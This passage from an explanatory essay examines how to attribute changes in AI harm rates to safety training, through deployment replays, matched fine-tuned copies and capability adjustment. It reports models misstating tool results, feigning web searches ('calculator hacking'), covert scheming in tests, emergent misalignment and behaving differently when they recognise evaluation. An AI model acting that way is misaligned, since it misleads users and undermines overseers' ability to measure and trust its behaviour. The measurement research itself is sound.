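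- The production failure rates for several weeks on each side of the update, with counts, margins of error and the model that wrote each reply.
- Grades for stored replies from both versions under the old rules and the new ones, from one unchanged grader, with serious failures counted separately.
- The source of the test conversations, and both versions' scores on a second test built from the *October* version's failures. If the August version did much better on that one, selection would explain much of the original gap. Replaying ordinary conversations, as OpenAI has since done for other models, would avoid the issue.
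- Clinicians' ratings of the August and October versions on the same conversations, without telling the clinicians which version wrote which answer.
- Results from users whom OpenAI assigned at random to one version or the other during the same weeks. It ran such a test for GPT-5.1 in November, but reported only the direction of each change and warned of wide error bars.

Even a random comparison would measure the whole version effect, so isolating the safety training would also take an October version built without it.

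The technology newsletter Platformer hoped that within six months or a year OpenAI would publish data on whether its changes had made the harms less common. Almost seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported further improvements of 16% to 52%, but these all came from internal tests of difficult cases, and it gave no production rate. The July 2026 paper by Williams and colleagues gives production rates for the reasoning models but not for the two versions of GPT-5 Instant. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, failures involving emotional reliance rose from about 13 to 32 per 100,000 replies.

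## OpenAI's deployment simulation: the same conversations, a different model

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called *deployment simulation*, which uses ordinary ChatGPT conversations rather than hand-picked difficult ones. It removes the last reply from each conversation and has a newer model write a replacement. Williams and colleagues developed the method to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. It also helps explain why two models' harm rates differ, because when both answer the same messages, the difference cannot come from their users.

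### How the replay works

1. OpenAI samples user messages at random from recent conversations with a deployed model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and discards the rest. What remains is the *opening*.
2. The candidate model, which OpenAI is considering for release, writes the next reply in a setting built to resemble the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI was not yet tracking.
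4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list and freezes the grader's instructions for each. The share of replies that the grader then flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, OpenAI runs the same frozen graders on the model's real replies and compares the two rates.

Williams and colleagues write $X \to Y$ for model $X$ replying to openings from the deployment of model $Y$. For example, $5.4 \to 5.2$ means that GPT-5.4 replies to the openings of conversations people had with GPT-5.2. The rate of a given misbehaviour in that replay is $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$, and the rate in GPT-5.4's real deployment is $r(5.4)$.

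The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of OpenAI's reasoning models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the other nine involve deception, such as the model claiming to have finished a task when it has not. The sample leaves out business customers, users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

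### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

OpenAI registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day, so the new forecasts were blind to the outcome.

Here are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
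|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Some of these forecasts were very accurate. GPT-5.4 misstated tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, almost exactly as forecast. The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The rate was forecast to fall by 85% but more than tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

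In their main registered test, Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. They scored each by how probable it made the counts that OpenAI later observed. The forecasts scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so there is no evidence of an overall gain.

That average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The large gain on tool results and the large loss on fabricated facts (the fifth row of the table) almost cancel, and calculator hacking accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the remaining deficit. The forecasts looked better before the team corrected a clerical error in the registered baseline, which listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The error made "no change" look like a much worse guess than it was.

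The forecasts were more useful when behaviour changed a lot. OpenAI's difficult tests cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the production rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult tests did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 behaviours, the replay predicted the direction correctly for 84% of the larger changes. In six of the nine categories, it also estimated GPT-5.4's rates more closely than an extrapolation from the difficult tests did.

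This advantage is real, but the percentages overstate it. Nine of the 13 cases come from earlier releases, which OpenAI analysed in retrospect. Three of the difficult tests' six misses concern extremism, where no model failed the test, so it could not predict a direction of change. Without extremism, the simulation is right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult tests in 7.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale. Most of that correlation comes from differences between behaviours, since some are a hundred times as common as others under any model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation with the actual rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. Both were typically off by a factor of roughly 1.5.

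### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because the old openings differ from the new ones. To separate the two, OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4 on openings from its own deployment. The total error then splits exactly:

$$\ln\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)} = \underbrace{\ln\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{environment}} + \underbrace{\ln\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}}_{\text{openings}}$$

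The environment term compares a model's real replies with its replayed ones on the same kind of traffic, so it isolates the effect of the test setting. The openings term changes the source of the conversations while keeping the model and the setting fixed, so it isolates the effect of the traffic.

A forecast can be accurate because two errors cancel. Suppose GPT-5.4 misbehaves 20 times per 100,000 replies in production, 10 times when replayed on openings from its own conversations, and 20 times when replayed on openings from GPT-5.2's. The forecast matches the production rate only because the replay halves the rate and the older openings double it. In the next forecast, both errors may push the rate in the same direction.

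For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the traffic can explain only part of the error for calculator hacking. Even if newer openings would have raised that forecast by a factor of 2.5, from 1.7 to about 4.3 per 100,000, a factor of at least 8 must come from the environment. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, because in roughly 200,000 conversations the forecast rate amounts to three or four flagged replies, while the true rate would have produced about 70.

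Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between their replay software and the software behind ChatGPT. Tools are a harder problem. Web pages change, and a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or alter files. OpenAI can't run an unreleased model on live systems to find out whether it would damage them.

For coding agents, OpenAI therefore uses another language model to imitate the tools' responses. This imitator has access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. The team showed GPT-5.4 pairs of real and imitated sessions and had it pick the real one. It picked the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitator had none of these resources.

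The result is encouraging, but OpenAI tuned the imitation over eight rounds against the same kind of judge. A more capable model might detect flaws that GPT-5.4 missed.

### Variation within one deployment

Misbehaviour rates also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared how much rates varied from week to week within the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with how much they changed from one deployment to the next. At the median across behaviours, rates varied more within a deployment than between adjacent deployments, but above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were larger.

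For most behaviours, then, one reading before an update and one after it can't show that the new version made any difference, let alone why. Take the company whose rate fell from 40 to 30 per 100,000, and suppose that its weekly rates normally scatter by about 25% ($s = 0.25$ on the log scale). If the weeks are independent, the difference between the averages of $k$ weeks on each side has a standard error of

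$$s\sqrt{2/k}$$

With one week on each side, ordinary scatter could change the rate by up to a factor of 2 in either direction (the 95% range), while the fall from 40 to 30 is a factor of 1.33. The company would need about six weeks on each side to distinguish that fall from scatter, and more if the rate drifts so that neighbouring weeks resemble each other. It could distinguish a fivefold rise from scatter even with a single reading on each side.

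Part of the weekly variation is probably sampling noise. OpenAI's roughly 200,000 conversations with GPT-5 cover about 14 weeks. If each conversation contributed one graded reply, a behaviour with a rate of 40 per 100,000 would be flagged about six times a week. The counts for two such weeks would differ by a factor of 1.5 or more about half the time by chance alone.

Williams and colleagues warn that the comparison is also confounded by changes to the *system prompt* (the standing instructions a company places before every conversation) and by other adjustments during a deployment. A new system prompt may be a safety measure. If OpenAI told the model in week five to be more careful with some topic and the rate fell in week six, the new instruction would have caused the fall. An analyst who counted the fall as background variation would overestimate how much the rate moves when the company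 changes nothing, and might then dismiss a real version effect as noise. A dated log of system prompts, like micro1's log of code changes, would let the analyst treat those weeks separately.

The weekly variation also matters when choosing openings. The GPT-5.2 openings ended on 31 January, and the production window for GPT-5.4 began on 12 March. Williams and colleagues sampled from all of GPT-5.2's window to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent weeks might have given better forecasts.

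### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that somebody is testing it. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*, and OpenAI reports that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
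| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, shown the transcript, classifies it as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's written reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The reasoning concerns how somebody will oversee or score the model | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

On all three measures, the replay is far closer to real use than the conventional tests are. The separate copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The 5% of real conversations it wrongly flagged often involved users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

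Awareness would matter less for attribution if it distorted every model's score equally. But suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test cases when it recognises the test and in 10% when it does not. If it recognises a share $a$ of the cases, its measured rate is

$$a \times 2\% + (1-a) \times 10\%$$

An old model that recognises 10% of the cases as tests has a measured rate of 9.2%, and a new model that recognises 40% has a rate of 6.8%. The new model's rate is about a quarter lower, although both models would behave identically with real users who give no sign of a test.

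Both safety training and general training can raise $a$. In 2025 OpenAI trained its o3 model to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI cautioned that greater awareness of being tested might have confounded the results. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about joint research with OpenAI on o3, some of the alignment training at least doubled the model's evaluation awareness. In a separate training run on a larger model, awareness rose from 2% early in the run to 20.6% late in it. An analyst could therefore mistake more frequent recognition of tests for a successful intervention or a helpful change in capability.

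The error can also go the other way. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November 2026 study in which the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in roughly similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though mentions of being tested were far more common there.

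Hsu and Arnesen's explanation is that models behave differently depending on what they think the test is for. The success rate was 61.3% when models correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings. It was only 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the warning for a trick and ignored it.

How much the gap varies between models matters more here than its size. Two models that behaved identically in real use could differ by 27 points on this test if one had the smallest gap and the other the largest. However, OpenAI's December 2026 post *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the test was still somewhat useful for ranking them.

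According to the same post, a model can still recognize a replay from inconsistencies in the imitated tool responses, and newer models are better at spotting them. The reassuring figures for GPT-5.2 come from chat, where the opening of a conversation is mostly text that a real person wrote. OpenAI would have to repeat the measurement for each new model, particularly for coding agents.

### What a replay can attribute

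To isolate the version effect, an analyst has both models answer the same openings and compares the results:

$$\ln r(X\to Y) - \ln r(Y\to Y) = \Delta_{\text{intervention}} + \Delta_{\text{capability}} + \text{difference in replay error}$$

The traffic and grader terms cancel, as they do with any fixed inputs. The replay error also cancels if the artificial environment multiplies both models' rates by the same factor.

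The old model's rate has to come from a replay too. A table in Williams and colleagues' paper lists a replay rate for each model, and the GPT-5.2 figures presumably come from GPT-5.2 answering its own openings. All rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Production, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Ratio | Replay, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 and 39.0 | 2.19 | 14.3 and 25.1 | 1.76 |
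| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 and 15.9 | 0.64 | 26.2 and 15.9 | 0.61 |
| Harassment | 56.0 and 63.4 | 1.13 | 37.6 and 36.5 | 0.97 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 and 110.2 | 1.24 | 100.3 and 92.1 | 0.92 |

In the replay, GPT-5.4's harassment rate (36.5) is nearly the same as GPT-5.2's (37.6). If OpenAI had instead compared GPT-5.4's replayed rate with GPT-5.2's production rate (56.0), it would have reported a 35% improvement, most of which comes from the difference between the production and replay environments.

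The other rows show what a plain before-and-after comparison would get wrong. The new model accounts for most of the rise in hate and all of the fall in violent wrongdoing. Sexual content rose by 24% in production, but GPT-5.4 produced slightly less of it than GPT-5.2 on the same openings, so the rise more likely came from changes in traffic than from the model. These ratios are imprecise. With around 200,000 openings, chance could move the harassment ratio by about a third in either direction.

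OpenAI made this comparison before releasing GPT-5.5. It had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continue the same openings from its employees' coding sessions (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, though nearly all cases were low severity. The rate of more serious cases, at level 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, was 0.01% for both models, and neither reached level 4.

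The errors don't always cancel. In its ChatGPT replays, OpenAI found more fabricated facts with GPT-5.5, but it suspects the software that removes identifying details from conversations may cause false alarms at different rates for the two models.

The version effect also depends on which traffic the analyst holds fixed. On GPT-5.1's openings, GPT-5.2 helped with violent wrongdoing 6.2 times per 100,000 replies, less than half as often as GPT-5.1 (14.8). But in production, the rate rose from 19.7 with GPT-5.1 to 24.9 with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's replay rate on its own openings was apparently 26.2, about four times its rate on the older ones. Unless OpenAI changed the replay software between these runs, GPT-5.2 was safer than GPT-5.1 on the old traffic, and the traffic changed afterwards. The limit of 2.5 on errors from old openings comes from GPT-5.4 alone and may not hold for other releases.

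Each replay also includes only one reply from the new model. The old model wrote all the earlier replies in the opening, so effects that build up over a conversation are missing. For example, if a new model is a little warmer in every message, a lonely user may become attached to it after 20 messages, but the replay would contain 19 replies from the old model and only one from the new one. In a comparison of GPT-5.4's openings with GPT-5.2's, this gradual effect would count as a change in traffic, because GPT-5.4 helped to write its own openings.

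Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. Still, GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance three times as often as forecast. That would fit an effect that builds up slowly, but an inaccurate environment could also explain it.

The replay can measure harms only down to a rate of about 1 in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which recommends adversarial tests for anything rarer. Weighted sampling of the kind Pinterest uses could lower that limit if researchers can find the risky openings in old conversations.

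Even a perfect replay would measure only the combined effect of changes in safety training and capability between versions. GPT-5.4 may have produced more hateful content because its safety training was weaker, or because its greater capability, such as more skill at writing a bigoted character on request, outweighed better safety training. To find out which, OpenAI would have to run the same conversation openings through a version of GPT-5.4 without the new safety training.

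## Training the same model with and without the intervention

A developer can isolate the effect of safety training by comparing the new model with a copy trained the same way but without that step. If both answer the same inputs, any difference in their harm rates comes from the safety training, apart from sampling error and chance differences between training runs.

The developer still has to decide what training, if any, the copy gets in place of the safety training. If it gets none, the comparison also includes the effect of further training on any data at all, which can be large. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) *fine-tuned* two small models, meaning that he trained the finished models further on a small dataset. It had 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B,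 refused 87% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 79% after fine-tuning on the correct answers, and 62% after fine-tuning on the harmful ones.

The harmful answers seem to have cut refusals by 25 percentage points compared with the original model, but they cut refusals by only 16 points compared with the copy that learned from correct answers. The other 9 points would be an effect of fine-tuning itself, although with 35 test requests a drop of that size could be chance. The drop was clearer in two other cases, where correct medical advice alone cut refusals by 19 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points in Qwen when Kaplan switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

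Kaplan therefore uses the copy trained on correct advice as his baseline. The equivalent for safety training would be a copy trained on the same number of ordinary, harmless conversations. Comparing against that copy measures the effect of the safety training's *content*. If the company would otherwise have skipped safety training, a copy with no extra training is the better baseline.

### Why outsiders rarely have both copies

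Outsiders can't train a copy of the model that lacks safety training, and companies have a good reason not to share one, since it might answer dangerous requests.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (July 2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, argued that companies should at least publish the results of both *pre-mitigation* and *post-mitigation* evaluations. The first test what a model can do before the company adds safeguards, and the second test whether the safeguards work. A model may look safe after mitigation only because it knows too little to be dangerous. If the company then puts the same weak safeguards on a more capable model, the earlier result won't show whether the new model is safe.

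At that time, most of the companies reviewed reported only pre-mitigation or only post-mitigation results. OpenAI had published both for its o1 model. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and Google had reported only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5.

Bowen and colleagues had no pre-mitigation models either, so they used a substitute. They asked four models questions from WMDP-Chem, a test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge whose questions are innocuous enough not to trigger safety filters. Then they rewrote the questions as requests that a malicious person might make, and counted how often each model complied:

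| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% to 75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70% to 75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

These models are long out of date, but the table shows why both measurements are needed. A test that counted only harmful answers could have given o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro similar scores. But o1 was much better at chemistry, so an attacker who got past its refusals would have gained more.

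The chemistry questions are a seriously limited substitute for a pre-mitigation test. They measure a model's knowledge, so they work as a substitute only if the safeguards left that knowledge intact, and they can't show how often o1 would have complied without its safety training. Bowen and colleagues could say that o1 refused more often than GPT-4o, which had about as much knowledge, but not how much of the difference came from safety training. They recommended giving government institutes access to pre-mitigation models under strict security, which would let the institutes find out.

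Outsiders can make their own copies of *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Some developers also publish the *base model*, which has learned to continue text but has had no further training. But developers train the chatbot to follow instructions as well as to be safe, so comparing it with the base model doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

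Three studies from 2026, including Kaplan's, therefore start from a finished open-weight model and fine-tune it in ways that might damage its safety, roughly the reverse of what a developer does. The studies show how the design works and where it can mislead, but they can't show how much safety training achieves in ChatGPT or Claude.

### When a broken model looks dangerous, or safe

Matched copies have the same capability before the training, but the training may change it, which can cause grading errors. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, when they fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. The datasets covered school mathematics, multiple-choice science, science questions with written reasoning, true-or-false questions about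 a passage, and general instructions.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly argue that researchers should choose the settings for such experiments, including how long to train, as a real user would, to make the model good at its new task. They say researchers should also report that performance alongside safety. Earlier studies often picked these settings arbitrarily, and safety results can depend on them. For example, harm rates generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell again.

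The fine-tuned models received 1,840 unsafe questions. Models trained on multiple-choice science questions had learned to answer with a single letter, and many kept doing so whatever the question. A model trained on true-or-false questions replied "FALSE" to a user who claimed to have killed a friend and wanted help destroying the evidence. The grader, Llama Guard 3, labelled this reply unsafe, although it gave the user no help.

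Mistakes of this kind can greatly raise the measured harm rate. After the multiple-choice training, it rose from 27% to 49% for Qwen3-4B and from 7% to 36% for Qwen3-8B. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's harm rates tended to be higher when its output was less coherent, and that Llama Guard had flagged many of its one-letter answers. An analyst who saw only the flag rates would mistake this loss of capability for damage to the models' safety training.

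A broken model can also look safe. The study's other grader, from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, checks only whether a reply complies with the request. Under its instructions, a reply that is just a stray letter does not comply, so it should get the same label as a refusal. That label is fair, because the reply gave no help, but a company that saw this result after safety training would be wrong to conclude that its model had learned to refuse.

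Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring *perplexity* alongside safety. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, in this case the much older GPT-2, predicts a text. Incoherent text usually scores high. Another check is to send both copies harmless requests of similar difficulty. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests should still answer these properly, but a broken model will not.

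Even for coherent models, the result depended on the test. After the mathematics training, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench's questions but less safe on a set of unambiguously harmful questions from another benchmark.

### A rule for flagging capability loss

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for how much capability a model can lose before its safety results become suspect. Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and hallucination.

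They discard incoherent answers before calculating the rates, and measure capability on separate tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following that need no language-model grader. If a model's average capability falls by more than five percentage points while its misbehaviour rises, they flag the result as potentially confounded. This check matters most for behaviours graded against a reference answer, because a model that has forgotten a fact may give the same wrong answer as one that has become careless about the truth.

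Domingues and colleagues measure a rise in misbehaviour as a share of the greatest rise possible. For example, a rise from 20% to 60% covers half of the distance to 100%, so it counts as 0.5. Two models lost more than five points of capability on average:

| Model | Change in capability (points) | Rise in misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.7 | 0.565 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −5.9 | 0.217 |
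| Gemma-3-12B (for comparison) | +1.3 | 0.220 |

Ministral lost the most capability and misbehaved the most, so part of its rise in misbehavior may come from the lost capability. But the two Gemma models had almost the same rise, although only the smaller one had become less capable. A model can therefore show a rise of this size without losing capability.

The flag only indicates that capability loss may matter. To estimate how much of the rise in misbehaviour came from the content of the training, Domingues and colleagues trained a matched copy for each fine-tune. For twelve of the thirteen datasets, the copy was trained on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. Misbehaviour rose by 0.233 on average in the models trained on bad answers and fell by 0.023 in the matched copies. The two groups' changes in capability differed by only 1.5 points, and capability loss was only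 weakly correlated with misbehaviour, so it can explain little of the average gap in misbehaviour.

The remaining dataset shows why the match has to be close. Domingues and colleagues compared insecure code with secure code written for different prompts. Ministral's misbehaviour rose by 0.275 after training on the secure code, while no other matched copy in the study exceeded 0.09. For that pair, the comparison can't separate the effect of the insecure answers from the effect of training on code.

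The study also has only one training run for each combination of model and dataset, and its paper is inconsistent about whether both copies in a pair used the same random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training). Neither limitation should matter much for an average over about a hundred pairs. Chance has a larger effect on a single pair, so a company with only one should repeat the training a few times to measure how much the results vary.

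A company would need to change the rule before using it on safety training. The rule flags a loss of capability only when misbehaviour rises, but safety training should make misbehaviour fall. The company should be suspicious when capability and harm fall together, because a damaged model would produce that pattern.

Discarding incoherent answers helps here, but the training itself affects which answers remain, so the two copies' rates may cover different questions. For Qwen3-8B, the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points. Domingues and colleagues recalculated all their results using only the questions to which both the original and the fine-tuned model had given gradable answers, and the ranking did not change. This is a sensible check for any comparison that leaves out some answers.

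### What a second proxy adds

Kaplan trained a series of copies instead of just two, raising the share of harmful answers in the training data from 0% to 100% across the series while keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. He therefore knew how strong the intervention was for each copy and could check whether his measurements changed with it.

He used two kinds of proxy. The behavioural one was the share of replies in which the model declined chances to gain more resources, access or autonomy than its task required. The other was an *internal reading*, which measures how far the network's activity has moved in a direction that researchers associate with a trait, in this case power-seeking.

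For Llama 3.1 8B, both proxies showed a large change, but they agreed less well on its size. When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, the share of acceptable replies was 19 points lower than in the copy trained on correct advice, which was 61% of the fall at the highest dose. The internal reading had made 94% of its full shift by then.

Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, and for this model the two proxies diverged:

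| Harmful share of training answers | Fall in acceptable replies, reasoning on (points) | Fall in acceptable replies, reasoning off (points) | Internal reading (share of its full shift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 100% |

With reasoning on, the replies showed no detectable change in the first three rows, but the internal reading rose steadily. Kaplan then tested the same copies with reasoning off, and their behaviour roughly tracked the internal reading. The training had already changed the model, but the change didn't appear in its replies when it reasoned first. Kaplan found very few signs that the model was reasoning towards a bad answer and then giving a good one. He recommends testing reasoning models in both settings, since operators often shorten or switch off reasoning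 to save money.

Kaplan had another language model rate the same replies on a seven-point scale, and it also found no change at the 75% dose. Both graders were right about the replies they read, so adding the second one didn't reveal the problem. The internal reading didn't depend on those replies, and its disagreement with the graders gave Kaplan a reason to test the model in another setting. A company evaluating safety training could use the same check, because a fall in the model's harm rate may hold only in the setting the company tested.

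The internal reading alone would have been misleading. Fine-tuning on *correct* advice moved Qwen's power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful answers then moved it, but that copy behaved no more selfishly than the original. The reading evidently responds to fine-tuning of any kind, so only the difference between matched copies is evidence about harm. Two copies trained on the same data with different random seeds also differed by 16% of the full shift, so the last column of the table is approximate.

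Kaplan tested two small models, and the evidence for a sudden change in Qwen's replies between 75% and 90% comes from few training runs. Nobody yet knows whether larger reasoning models behave the same way.

### Two correct answers to one question

A company with matched copies of a model, reliable graders and plenty of data can still get two different but correct answers to the question of how much harm its safety training prevented.

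Treat harm again as a product, here of *compliance* (the share of harmful requests that the model goes along with) and *usefulness* (the share of those in which its answer really helps). The old model has a compliance of 0.5 and a usefulness of 0.4. The new model has had safety training, which lowers compliance to 0.2, but it is also more capable, which raises usefulness to 0.7. Harm therefore falls from 0.20 to 0.14 per request. Two further models complete the comparison:

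| | Old capability (usefulness 0.4) | New capability (usefulness 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the training (compliance 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| With the training (compliance 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.14 |

There are two ways to get from 0.20 to 0.14:

- If the training comes first, it changes harm by −0.12 (from 0.20 to 0.08), and the new capability then adds 0.06.
- If the capability comes first, it adds 0.15 (from 0.20 to 0.35), and the training then changes harm by −0.21.

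Both routes add up to −0.06, but the training prevents more harm when the model is more capable. In each case, it stops the model from complying with an extra 30% of requests. With the old capability, 40% of those answers would have been useful, so the training lowers the harm rate by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. With the new capability, 70% would have been useful, so it lowers the rate by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

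The figure of −0.12 is the effect the training would have had on the old model. A company would use it to decide whether to patch that model or wait for the upgrade. The figure of −0.21 shows how much harm would return if the company removed the training from its current model, so the company would use it to decide whether to keep the training.

Comparing two copies of the new model, one with the training and one without, gives only the −0.21 figure. To find the −0.12 figure, the company would also have to apply the training to the old model. It could average the two and attribute −0.165 to the training, which avoids choosing an order, but averaging wouldn't answer either of the company's questions.

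Taking logarithms removes the disagreement in this example, because the training multiplies harm by 0.4 at either level of capability. The training contributes −0.916 and the new capability contributes +0.560, whichever is counted first. This holds only because the example assumes that the training has the same effect on compliance in both models. Suppose the old model was worse at recognising harmful requests, and the training would have lowered its compliance only to 0.3. The training would then multiply harm by 0.6 in the old model and by 0.4 in the new one, and the order would matter on the logarithmic scale too.

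### When safety training lowers capability

Real safety training may change a model's usefulness, unlike the training in the example. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models before and after further training on legal and medical data. It measured what each model could do separately from what it did by default, and found losses that ordinary knowledge tests would miss. After legal training, for example, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a standard knowledge test but 16.4% lower on tests of how well its abilities carried over to other languages.

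The training method also mattered. Imitating example answers did the most damage, while learning from comparisons between better and worse answers did less and sometimes restored abilities the model had lost. None of this was safety training as such, but developers use both methods to make models safer.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured the trade-off more directly with SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts a fine-tuned model to preserve its earlier safety training. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on mathematics problems:

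| Version | Accuracy on mathematics | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The safest version lost almost 19 points of accuracy, but the most accurate version lost less than one point and kept most of the safety gain, so most of that gain didn't require the model to get worse at mathematics. On science questions, however, even the most accurate SafeLoRA version of the smallest Llama model was 8 points less accurate than the version with ordinary fine-tuning, while for some Qwen models SafeLoRA improved both accuracy and safety.

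If matched copies show a loss of capability that repeats across training runs, the loss is a result of the safety training, and any harm it prevents is part of the training's effect. The analyst should not remove it as a *confounder*, which is another cause of harm that changes along with the training without being a result of it. For example, if a company adds safety training and switches to a smaller network in the same update, the smaller network is a confounder. However, if the loss changes the measured harm rate only by confusing the grader, as when Llama Guard flagged one-letter answers, the change is a measurement error that the analyst should correct.

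An analyst may still want to know how much the training changed the model's willingness to do harm, apart from its ability. Suppose the training had left compliance at 0.5 but reduced usefulness from 0.7 to 0.28. Harm would be 0.14 and the total effect −0.21, the same as for training that taught the model to refuse.

A loss of capability might be what the company wanted if it had removed knowledge of weapons chemistry on purpose. If it had made the model worse at everything, ordinary users would suffer too, and the safety gain would probably not last. An upgrade that restored usefulness to 0.7 would bring the harm rate back to 0.35, whereas a model that had learned to refuse would stay at 0.14 as long as its compliance remained at 0.2. Evaluators therefore need to measure compliance and usefulness separately in both copies, because the harm rate alone doesn't show whether the model lost capability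 or learned to refuse.

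## Comparing many models while adjusting for capability

Outsiders without matched copies of a model can still test finished models from many developers. If more capable models tend to score better on a safety test, an analyst can estimate the usual score for a given level of capability and check whether a particular model scores above or below it. This requires a measure of capability and enough models to establish the pattern. It also assumes that differences between developers' models show how capability affects harm.

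### Which safety tests mostly measure capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything beyond capability. Their title is their word for presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. They proceeded in three steps:

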